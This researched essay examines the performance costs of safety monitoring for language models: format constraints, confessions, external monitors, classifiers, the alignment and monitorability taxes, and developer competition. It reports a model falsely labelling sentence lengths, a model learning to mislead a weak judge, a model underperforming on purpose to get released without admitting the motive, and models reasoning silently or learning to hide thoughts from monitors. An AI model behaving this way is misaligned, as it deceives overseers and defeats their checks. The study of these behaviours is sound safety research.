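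Most of the accuracy loss came from asking for a format. The open models averaged 61.5% with no format, 57.3% when the prompt requested one, and 55.7% when the software also enforced it. Enforcement raised the share of answers in a valid format from 56% to 92% but lowered accuracy by only another 1.6 points. So asking a model to follow a rule can lower its accuracy even if it often fails to follow the rule. If safety rules work the same way, a developer could lose accuracy without getting reliable monitoring.

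### Reasoning first and formatting afterwards

Lee and colleagues tried two ways of separating the reasoning from the formatting. In the first, the model answered a prompt that didn't mention a format, then converted its answer in a second pass. In the second, the prompt specified the format from the start, but the model could think privately before writing its answer. The table shows the change in maths accuracy compared with an unformatted answer, averaged over the four formats. The last column compares each model with its own unformatted answers after private thinking.

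| Change in maths accuracy (points) | Format while reasoning | Answer freely, then format | Think privately, then format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −7 | +2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −8 | −1 | +1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −5 | +3 | −2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −7 | +1 | 0 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −10 | 0 | −3 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −6 | +1 | 0 |

The last column is the better test of whether timing matters. When the model answers freely, the request isn't in the prompt while it reasons, so this would help even if the loss came only from distracting text. With private thinking, the request is in the prompt throughout, and most of the loss still disappears. Easy problems don't explain this, because Qwen3-32B answered only 52% of the science questions correctly even with private thinking, and adding a format lowered its score by about 1 point.

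On science questions, OLMo 3.1 32B scored 8 points higher with two passes than with no format. Removing interference can't explain a score above the no-format baseline. The second pass may have given the model another chance to settle on an answer, or turned an unclear answer into one the scoring program could read. Testing a second pass with no format would show how much of the improvement came from having another attempt.

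Private thinking was also less reliable than two passes. Compared with formatting during the reasoning, it significantly improved scores in 43 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and significantly worsened them in 11. Two passes improved scores in 42 and worsened them in only 2, but used about twice as many tokens. Private thinking didn't help with writing essays and other prose in the document format LaTeX, where a model can plan privately but still has to compose and format the sentences at the same time. GPT-5 nano's writing scores fell by 4.8 points in one pass, 1.5 in two passes and 7.9 with private thinking.

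Fan tested a third arrangement, in which a model reasoned in plain language and then put its solution into JSON within the same response. The share of the loss that this recovers is

recovery = (accuracy with later formatting − accuracy with simultaneous formatting) / (accuracy with no format − accuracy with simultaneous formatting)

GPT-4o mini scored 59.6% on hard maths with no required format, 37.4% when it had to format its work while solving the problem, and 56.7% when it formatted afterwards. Formatting afterwards therefore recovered 87% of the 22.2-point loss. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered about 80%, but it had lost much of its accuracy by reaching the token limit. GPT-4o did better when it formatted afterwards than with no required format, probably because the two-stage prompt helped it organise its work.

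These results are evidence against the training view of why formats hurt performance, because the weights were the same throughout, but they don't show that reasoning and formatting compete for capacity. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of formatted answers were shorter than the unformatted ones, typically by about 160 tokens, and that correct answers most often became wrong where the length changed most. A format may lead a model to write less of its reasoning, and private thinking would then help by letting the model reason outside the formatted answer.

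Fan reports an extreme case in which GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 60% to 10% when the interface forced it to reply only by filling in the inputs of a software function. Accuracy fell because the model had little space for reasoning and wrote hardly any, so the result is not evidence that two tasks interfere.

### Moving the safety check within one model

A developer can also choose when a model checks for safety. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) describes a model that summarises the answer it would give, checks the summary against a safety policy, and then replies or refuses. The user sees only the final reply. This resembles formatting after reasoning, except that the check can change the answer.

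*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes PreSafe, a method that trains a model to decide whether a request is safe before it begins to reason. After this training, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters scored about the same in maths and science as before. R2D, a rival method that trains a model to assess safety at each step of its reasoning, lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on all three tests.

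That is what we would expect if safety checks harm performance only when they happen during the reasoning. But the two methods also train the model differently, so R2D's training may have done lasting damage to the model's reasoning. Testing the R2D model with its step-by-step assessments switched off would separate the two explanations. Deciding at the start also has a weakness, because the model can judge only the request and not the reasoning that follows.

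### Reports after the answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes self-monitoring that begins only after the model has answered. The model then receives a further message requesting a "confession", in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, reports whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

OpenAI used two separate rewards to train a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write confessions about its answers. One reward scores the answer for qualities like correctness and helpfulness, and the other scores the confession only for honesty. Suppose a model earns 0.8 for an answer that cheats on a test. If it admits the cheating, it keeps the 0.8 and also earns the reward for an honest confession. Deducting points from the answer for what the confession revealed would have given the model an incentive to hide the cheating.

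In one example, a user asks for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model can't count the words reliably, so it writes "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever the true length. Its confession reports that the sentences don't have the required lengths. OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that such labels could mislead. The model learned to produce answers that misled the judge, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end of training they disclosed nearly every failure.

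Across tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it 4.4% of the time on average. If that is a share of all answers, the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. For example, if the model broke an instruction in half of its answers, it would have failed to confess 8.8% of those violations.

The effect on the main task is unclear. OpenAI compared the model with one trained the same way but without confessions, but the announcement gives no figures for how well each performed on ordinary problems. As with Ji and colleagues' self-assessments, the loss is probably small because the model confesses after it answers, though expecting to confess might change how it reasons. The reward for honesty also never affects the reward for the answer, but both change the same weights, so training on confessions could still affect the model's reasoning.

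### What a model can notice in retrospect

Most of the missed violations came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Asking the model for a report later doesn't help with a mistake it can't recognise, and Theron's models also had trouble recognising mistakes while reasoning.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, add that a model may answer honestly only about what it is asked to confess. Someone reading the whole chain of thought might notice a problem that nobody had asked about. In one test, a model had a reason to do badly on purpose, because its developers would not have released it if it scored high. After training, the model often admitted the wrong answers in its confessions but not the motive.

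A confession also reports a violation without preventing it. That may be enough for a rule against deceptive answers, because a developer can still withhold the answer. It wouldn't be enough for a model that acts while it reasons, because a later confession can't undo an action the model has already taken, such as sending an email.

### A second model that reads along

An external monitor can intervene earlier. *SOMA* (Qian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) pairs a reasoning model with Jev, a fast model that estimates the probability that a given statement about a text is true. The reasoning model pauses about every 256 tokens while Jev reads the latest part of its reasoning. For example, Jev might estimate the probability that the model has already found an answer and is rechecking it for no stated reason.

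A simple program then decides whether to intervene. It keeps a running score, which it updates after each reading:

new score = max(0, old score + ln(p / (1 − p)))

Here p is Jev's probability, and ln is the natural logarithm. The score rises when p is above 0.5 and falls when p is below 0.5. When the score first rises above zero, the program inserts a reminder into the reasoning and resets the score. If the score then reaches a set threshold, the program ends the reasoning and makes the model answer or decline.

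One question didn't give enough information to answer it. It asked for the longest piece of a 20-metre pole after it was cut into "many pieces". Jev's second reading gave a probability of 0.75, which raised the score to 1.10, and the program inserted a reminder. The next two readings, 0.87 and 0.90, added 1.90 and 2.20. Their total of 4.10 passed the threshold of 3, and the model declined to answer after 1,245 tokens. Without the monitor, it had written 32,768 tokens without reaching an answer.

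Qian and colleagues tested the system on two 8-billion-parameter models. They used it to stop needless rechecking on ordinary problems and, separately, to make the models decline questions that have no answer.

| Without monitor → with monitor | Qwen3-8B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problems solved | 91.0% → 91.3% | 84.4% → 84.8% |
| Tokens written on ordinary problems | 36% fewer | 16% fewer |
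| Unanswerable questions declined | 70.5% → 87.2% | 38.2% → 59.4% |
| Answerable questions solved | 88.7% → 84.9% | 82.4% → 80.7% |
| Answerable questions declined | 2.4% → 8.0% | 2.1% → 4.8% |

On ordinary problems, monitoring reduced token use without lowering average accuracy. In the other test, the share of answerable questions that the models solved fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, largely because the monitor made them decline questions they could have answered. An external monitor can therefore lower performance through false alarms, even though the reasoning model does almost none of the monitoring.

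Interrupting a model can also prevent it from correcting itself. One model made a slip while calculating the eighth term of a sequence and got 81/625. It had begun to recheck the result when the monitor classified the rechecking as pointless and ended the reasoning, so the wrong answer stood. Without the interruption, the model would have found the inconsistency and reached the correct answer, 243/625. Jev had described the text accurately but wasn't assessing whether the answer was right.

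The savings in the table don't include the monitor's own work, and Qian and colleagues didn't measure the delay it adds. With a pause roughly every 300 tokens, a 2,700-token solution needs about nine calls to Jev, which reads up to 2,048 tokens each time. Reading tokens usually costs much less than writing them, but nine calls to a paid service could cancel much of the saving.

These monitors checked for faults that waste tokens or produce bad answers. Qian and colleagues suggest that the same system could check for unsafe reasoning, but they didn't test this. A safety monitor would be less likely to save tokens on harmless problems, because nothing in them would trigger it to cut the reasoning short.

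### The overhead of a production classifier

Anthropic uses separate classifiers to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They look for harmful content in conversations, not faults in reasoning, but they show the drawbacks a separate check can have at scale. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version needed 23.7% more computation and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the newer version, reports that such drawbacks had limited the first version's use.

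The newer version adds only about 1% to the computation. It checks every conversation with a linear probe, which is cheap because it reads activity the model has already produced. Only suspicious conversations go on to a larger classifier, which reads both the request and the reply. Roughly,

overhead = cost of the probe + share of conversations passed on × cost of the larger classifier

If the probe added 0.2% to the computation, the larger classifier added 40% whenever it ran, and the probe sent it 2% of conversations, together they would add 0.2% + 0.8%, or 1%. With these illustrative numbers, the probe could be oversensitive without adding much computation. A false alarm from the probe leads to a second look instead of a refusal.

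In a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Claude does no extra work for the classifiers, so its accuracy should be unchanged on the requests they let through, though Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

### What separation gives up

The three arrangements have different strengths, though nobody has compared them using the same model, rule and problems.

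| | The solver checks while reasoning | The solver checks afterwards | Another system checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risk to performance | Interference with the reasoning | Little expected, but not measured directly | False alarms |
| Extra work | Repeated checks | One report | Running the other system |
| Can redirect the reasoning | Yes | No | Only if it reads along |
| Can examine | Whatever the solver notices | Whatever the solver can still recognise | Written text, and sometimes internal activity |

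A later check wastes work when it finds a violation, because the model may have to start again, but this adds little work on average when violations are rare. Suppose a problem takes 900 tokens, and checking throughout adds 300. A single check at the end adds 100, and one solution in 20 fails it. Redoing and rechecking that solution takes 1,000 tokens, or 50 per problem on average, so the later check adds only 150 tokens per problem. The later check loses its advantage if violations are common or if the model can do harm before it finishes.

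An outsider can check a model's reasoning only if it is visible. Anthropic's experiment with the word "aquariums" showed that a model can represent something internally without writing it, and a monitor that reads only text would miss it. A probe can detect such content inside the model, but only the kinds its developers trained it to recognise. Developers can also use more computation to get reasoning that an outsider can read more reliably. This extra computation is known as the monitorability tax.

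A model might be able to check its own work better than a second system could. Barak and colleagues point out that a model writing a confession can still draw on its internal activity from when it produced the answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. They don't yet know how much this helps, and propose comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's. If the two are equally accurate, developers would lose little by having a second system do the checking.

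## What the cost means for adopting safety constraints

Developers choosing between these arrangements have to weigh the harm each one prevents against what they give up for it. AI safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance, money or time a developer gives up to build a system that reliably does what people want. It includes the performance a model loses by monitoring its own reasoning, the accuracy it loses in safety training, and the computation that a separate classifier uses.

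Wiktionary traces the term *alignment tax* to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to another researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax, according to the EA Forum's entry on the term. One is to get developers to accept it, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, for example by making the most capable methods easier to align.

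A developer that accepts a large loss of performance for safety may lose customers to one that doesn't. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on training models on people's ratings of their answers, calls this loss a tax and warns that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption". It describes training with human feedback as a low-tax technique.

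In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues made one of the first measurements of the alignment tax. Before each problem, they put 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words long in total. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did much worse with these conversations, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On a test of predicting words, the conversations slightly lowered accuracy for models of every size. The conversations didn't include any instruction to check anything, so the experiment didn't test self-monitoring. The researchers also didn't try an equally long prompt about something else, so length alone might explain why the smaller models did worse.

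### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a self-monitoring constraint lowers a model's accuracy by 2 percentage points on tasks worth $1 each, which costs $0.02 per task. Without monitoring, the model causes $10,000 of harm once in every 100,000 tasks, and monitoring prevents half of these harms.

benefit per task = chance of harm × size of harm × share prevented = 1/100,000 × $10,000 × 1/2 = $0.05

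Society gains $0.03 per task from monitoring. But suppose the developer bears only a fifth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business, and other people bear the rest.

| Per task | Society as a whole | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost | −$0.02 | −$0.02 |
| Harm prevented | +$0.05 | +$0.01 |
| Net result | +$0.03 | −$0.01 |

Monitoring is best overall, but it costs the developer a cent per task. The developer would profit from monitoring if it bore more than 40% of the harm, which a liability law might achieve, or if monitoring lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. These changes correspond to Christiano's two approaches.

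Competition can widen the gap. If the 2-point loss also leads customers to take one task in 50 to a rival, and each task is worth $0.50 in profit, the developer loses an average of another cent per task. Society doesn't lose that cent, because the rival earns it.

The result also depends on how often the harm occurs, which is hard to know. If it occurred less than once in 250,000 tasks, monitoring wouldn't be worth its cost even to society. If it occurred more than once in 50,000, monitoring would also save the developer more than it cost, leaving aside any lost customers.

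### A model of competing developers

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, turned the argument about competition into a mathematical model. Each developer buys computing power, or compute, and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B set how productive each kind of spending is, and α and β set how quickly the results grow with more compute. θ, the most important number, sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Jensen and colleagues call this trade-off a safety tax, a term they use more broadly than safety-training researchers do.

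Safety here means the odds that a developer doesn't cause a disaster, so a safety of 9 means odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance. If a disaster happens, nobody gets the prize and everyone suffers a penalty.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with a safety of 9 doubles both kinds of spending. This multiplies its safety by 2^(α − θβ). If θ is 0.5, safety rises to 10.7, and the chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 90% to 91.5%. If θ is 2, safety falls to 6.4, and the chance falls to 86.4%. Cheaper compute has a similar effect because developers buy more of it. Jensen and colleagues find that when the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example.

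They also asked what would happen if a government or supplier gave one developer cheaper compute. A large enough discount makes a disaster very unlikely, because that developer can win easily and spend freely on safety, but a small one can make a disaster more likely. Even a discount for the developer that fears disaster more can raise the risk, because its rival may neglect safety to keep up.

The model simplifies a lot by assuming that compute is the only input, the prize has a fixed size, and each developer makes a single choice, knowing everything about its rivals. Jensen and colleagues couldn't prove their main results, so they solved the model for many combinations of values and checked that the results held. The model also treats safety as something a developer gets by using compute, which fits monitoring that uses extra tokens better than monitoring that makes a language model less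 accurate.

Whether developers adopt a safety constraint depends most on how strongly performance affects their chance of winning the race. Suppose two developers each have a performance of 100 and one gives up 2% for safety. If the chance of winning is proportional to performance, that developer's chance falls only from 50% to 98/198, or 49.5%. But real customers might respond more sharply to small differences. If the chance of winning depended on the tenth power of performance, the same 2% would lower it to 45%. With a prize of $1 billion, the expected loss would be about $50 million instead of $5 million. Jensen and colleagues assume the proportional rule and don't test it against data, so their model can't show whether small performance losses deter developers.

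### Whether small costs deter developers

One argument that even small losses in performance will deter adoption is that they are much easier to detect than the benefits of monitoring. A 2-point drop in accuracy shows up clearly in a test of a few thousand problems. In the invented example, a million tasks would produce about 10 harms without monitoring and 5 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. A developer might therefore know how much accuracy it is losing but have no proof that monitoring prevents any harm. Cost has also limited the use of a real safeguard, the first version of Anthropic's classifiers.

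Developers have adopted some safeguards even after publishing their drawbacks. Anthropic kept its classifiers and reduced their overhead. DeepSeek kept its reward for reasoning in one language even though the reward slightly lowered R1's performance. *The case for a negative alignment tax* suggests that alignment could also make a system more capable, which would give developers a reason besides safety to adopt it. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which people are unlikely to buy unless they are both safe and good at driving.

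These examples don't show that a developer would accept a loss to prevent harm that falls mostly on other people, because the developers gained something themselves. DeepSeek's users found the reasoning easier to read, and Anthropic would suffer if someone used Claude to build a weapon. The examples are also a biased sample, since a developer that rejects a safeguard because the loss is too large has little reason to publish the figures.

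Whether a developer adopts a safety constraint seems to depend less on the size of the performance loss than on how that loss compares with the developer's own share of the benefit. A company selling legal advice might accept a 2-point loss because it could be liable for bad answers, while a company whose customers choose models by their maths scores might not.

### Monitoring only the risky tasks

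A developer can also reduce the performance loss by monitoring fewer tasks. Suppose that in the invented example, 5% of tasks account for 80% of the harm, and the developer can identify them in advance.

| Per task, averaged over all tasks | Monitor every task | Monitor the riskiest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost | $0.020 | $0.001 |
| Harm prevented | $0.050 | $0.040 |
| Net result for society | +$0.030 | +$0.039 |
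| Net result for the developer | −$0.010 | +$0.007 |

Monitoring only the riskiest 5% of tasks is better for society and is also profitable for the developer. Monitoring the other 95% would prevent another cent of harm per task but lose 1.9 cents' worth of accuracy, so it isn't worth doing on these numbers.

The cost per monitored task might be higher than the average suggests. On both the overlap and caution views, watching for weapons chemistry should hurt performance most on chemistry. If monitoring lowered accuracy on the risky tasks by 10 points instead of 2, it would cost $0.005 per task on average, and the developer would still come out $0.003 ahead. But the loss would fall almost entirely on people with legitimate chemistry questions, who might not find the tradeoff worthwhile.

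Finding the risky tasks is harder, because a user can disguise a dangerous request and a harmless request can lead to dangerous reasoning. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, writes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the potential for harm grows with an agent's access and the stakes of its task (an agent is a model that takes actions such as sending emails or running code). Access is a useful guide because the developer knows it before the task begins. A model that can only answer algebra questions needs less monitoring than one that can move money, however the request is worded.

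A developer can also wait until something looks suspicious and then question the model. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers asked models follow-up questions after the models had answered, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy". The questions made it easier for an outside monitor to tell what the models had done, and most of the improvement came from the new reasoning the models wrote, not from their replies. Follow-up questions add computation only when someone asks them, but like a confession, they come too late to prevent what the model has already done.

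### The monitorability tax

The readable reasoning that an external monitor depends on can have its own price. OpenAI defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. In one kind of test, researchers slip a hint into a question and see whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint changed the answer. The score combines two success rates:

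monitorability score = share of real cases the monitor catches × share of innocent cases it clears

A monitor that catches 80% of the cases and correctly clears 90% of the rest scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the rest.

OpenAI built 13 such evaluations, with 24 test environments in total. Its researchers also trained a family of models, the largest using about 100 times as much computation in initial training as the smallest. They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort (how much it writes before answering) and compared how easy the models were to monitor when they were equally good at maths, science and programming.

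A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI's explanation is that a large model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its thinking without writing anything down. The small model needed more total computation to match the large one, and OpenAI calls this extra computation the monitorability tax, a term it also uses for a loss of ability. If the developer instead used the extra computation to let the large model reason for longer, the large model would do slightly better than the small one but be harder to monitor.

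Suppose, as a made-up example, that a large model uses 10 units of computation per token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, while a small one uses 2 units per token and needs 7,000 tokens. The large model uses 10,000 units and the small one uses 14,000, so the tax is 40% more computation. The user may also have to wait longer. Even if the small model generates tokens three times as fast, it takes more than twice as long to finish. OpenAI didn't count this delay.

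The tax in this experiment comes from making external monitoring work, not from self-monitoring, because the models had no extra rule to follow. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models didn't fit the trend, so the size of the tax could change if the experiment were repeated. The ability tests also resembled the training problems, and a small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work.

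### Monitorability from ordinary training

Some monitorability may come without special effort. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They rewarded only correct answers and the right format, yet the models' reasoning often became easier to monitor. The table shows the average gain on the 0-to-1 score that OpenAI used.

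| Training problems | Gain in first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The gains in monitorability came mostly early in training, depended heavily on the training problems, and had little to do with ability. Models often got better at a subject without becoming easier to monitor in it, so a developer can't assume that a more accurate model will be more monitorable.

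The early gains are probably too high. Xiong and colleagues took the best score from the first 300 steps, and the best of several uncertain measurements tends to be higher than the true value. Later scores counted as gains only if they exceeded that peak, which exaggerates the difference between the two columns.

It's also unclear what the monitor was detecting. The gains were associated with more uniform responses and more attention to the prompt, but not with answers that depended more on the written reasoning. A model might therefore mention a hint more reliably without explaining any better how it reached its answer. Allowing longer reasoning during training seemed to reduce the gains, although OpenAI found that a trained model was easier to monitor when it reasoned for longer.

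Developers can also train for monitorability directly. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning makes its answer more predictable. For each problem, the model writes several chains of thought and answers, and the reward for one of them is roughly

reward = ln(probability of the answer given its own reasoning ÷ average probability given all the chains of thought)

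If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and an average probability of 0.2 across all the reasoning samples, the ratio is 4 and the reward, its natural log, is 1.39. If the reasoning doesn't change the answer's probability, the ratio is 1 and the reward is zero. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model isn't learning to get good ratings from one.

Researchers tested the new training on GPT-OSS-120B after training the model to reason more briefly, which saves tokens but leaves out steps. Another model rated how complete and understandable the reasoning was, on a scale from 0 to 4. The brevity training had lowered the average rating on graduate-level science questions from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the token savings. On competition maths, it recovered only 24% of the loss and kept 73% of the savings. Accuracy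 on the maths and on a broad test of knowledge stayed the same or improved. In this case, the developer gives up about a fifth to a quarter of the token savings to get more complete and understandable reasoning.

### What developers and regulators have done

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers of the most advanced models create good tests of monitorability, publish the results in the reports that accompany new models, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became harder to read during training. They accepted that a developer might give up a little monitorability for a large improvement in alignment.

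They also warned that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning may teach it to leave a thought out of the text while still acting on it. A constraint that barely reduces accuracy can therefore still make a model less safe.

OpenAI has done the most visible work on the tests. After its 2025 evaluations, it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (2026), which introduced a test of how well models can control what they write while reasoning. As the title suggests, OpenAI considers the lack of control reassuring, because a model that can't control what it writes can't easily hide anything from a monitor.

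A model needs some control over its reasoning to follow a self-monitoring constraint, such as keeping a subject out of its reasoning or flagging the subject whenever it comes up. Training models to follow such constraints could therefore also make them better at disguising their reasoning, which would make it less useful to an outside monitor even if the training doesn't reduce accuracy. Nobody has yet shown that this happens. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, training on instructions produced some of the largest gains in how much a monitor could tell from the reasoning, but the experiment didn't measure how well the models could disguise it.

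OpenAI's Astra tested the recommendation about release decisions in September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers thought the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had signed the 2025 recommendations, warned against a race into unmonitorability. Constantin adds that the EU's code of practice for AI developers turns the recommended reporting on monitorability into a filing to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models. The regulator learns of a loss of monitorability from the filing, but the filing alone doesn't make a developer give anything up to avoid it. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, takes the stricter view that AI can't become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

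Later findings suggest that keeping models monitorable will get harder. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning can also give models more control over what they write. OpenAI calls these imperfect measures of monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow. A year earlier, it had found that reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability at the scale it was then using. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening in the institute's pre-release tests.

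The blogger draganover (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that developers should publish, as OpenAI has done, how silent reasoning improves as their models get better at predicting text. Such figures would help show how the monitorability tax is changing. If the best models do more and more of their reasoning silently, a developer that insists on readable reasoning will have to give up more ability. The tax would then rise even if following a safety rule became easier for larger models.

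The more performance safety constraints take away, the stronger the case for coordination, because a developer that adopts them loses less ground if its rivals adopt them too. Pachocki called for international coordination and stronger safeguards in *An Alien Mind* (2026), published the day after Constantin's report on Astra.
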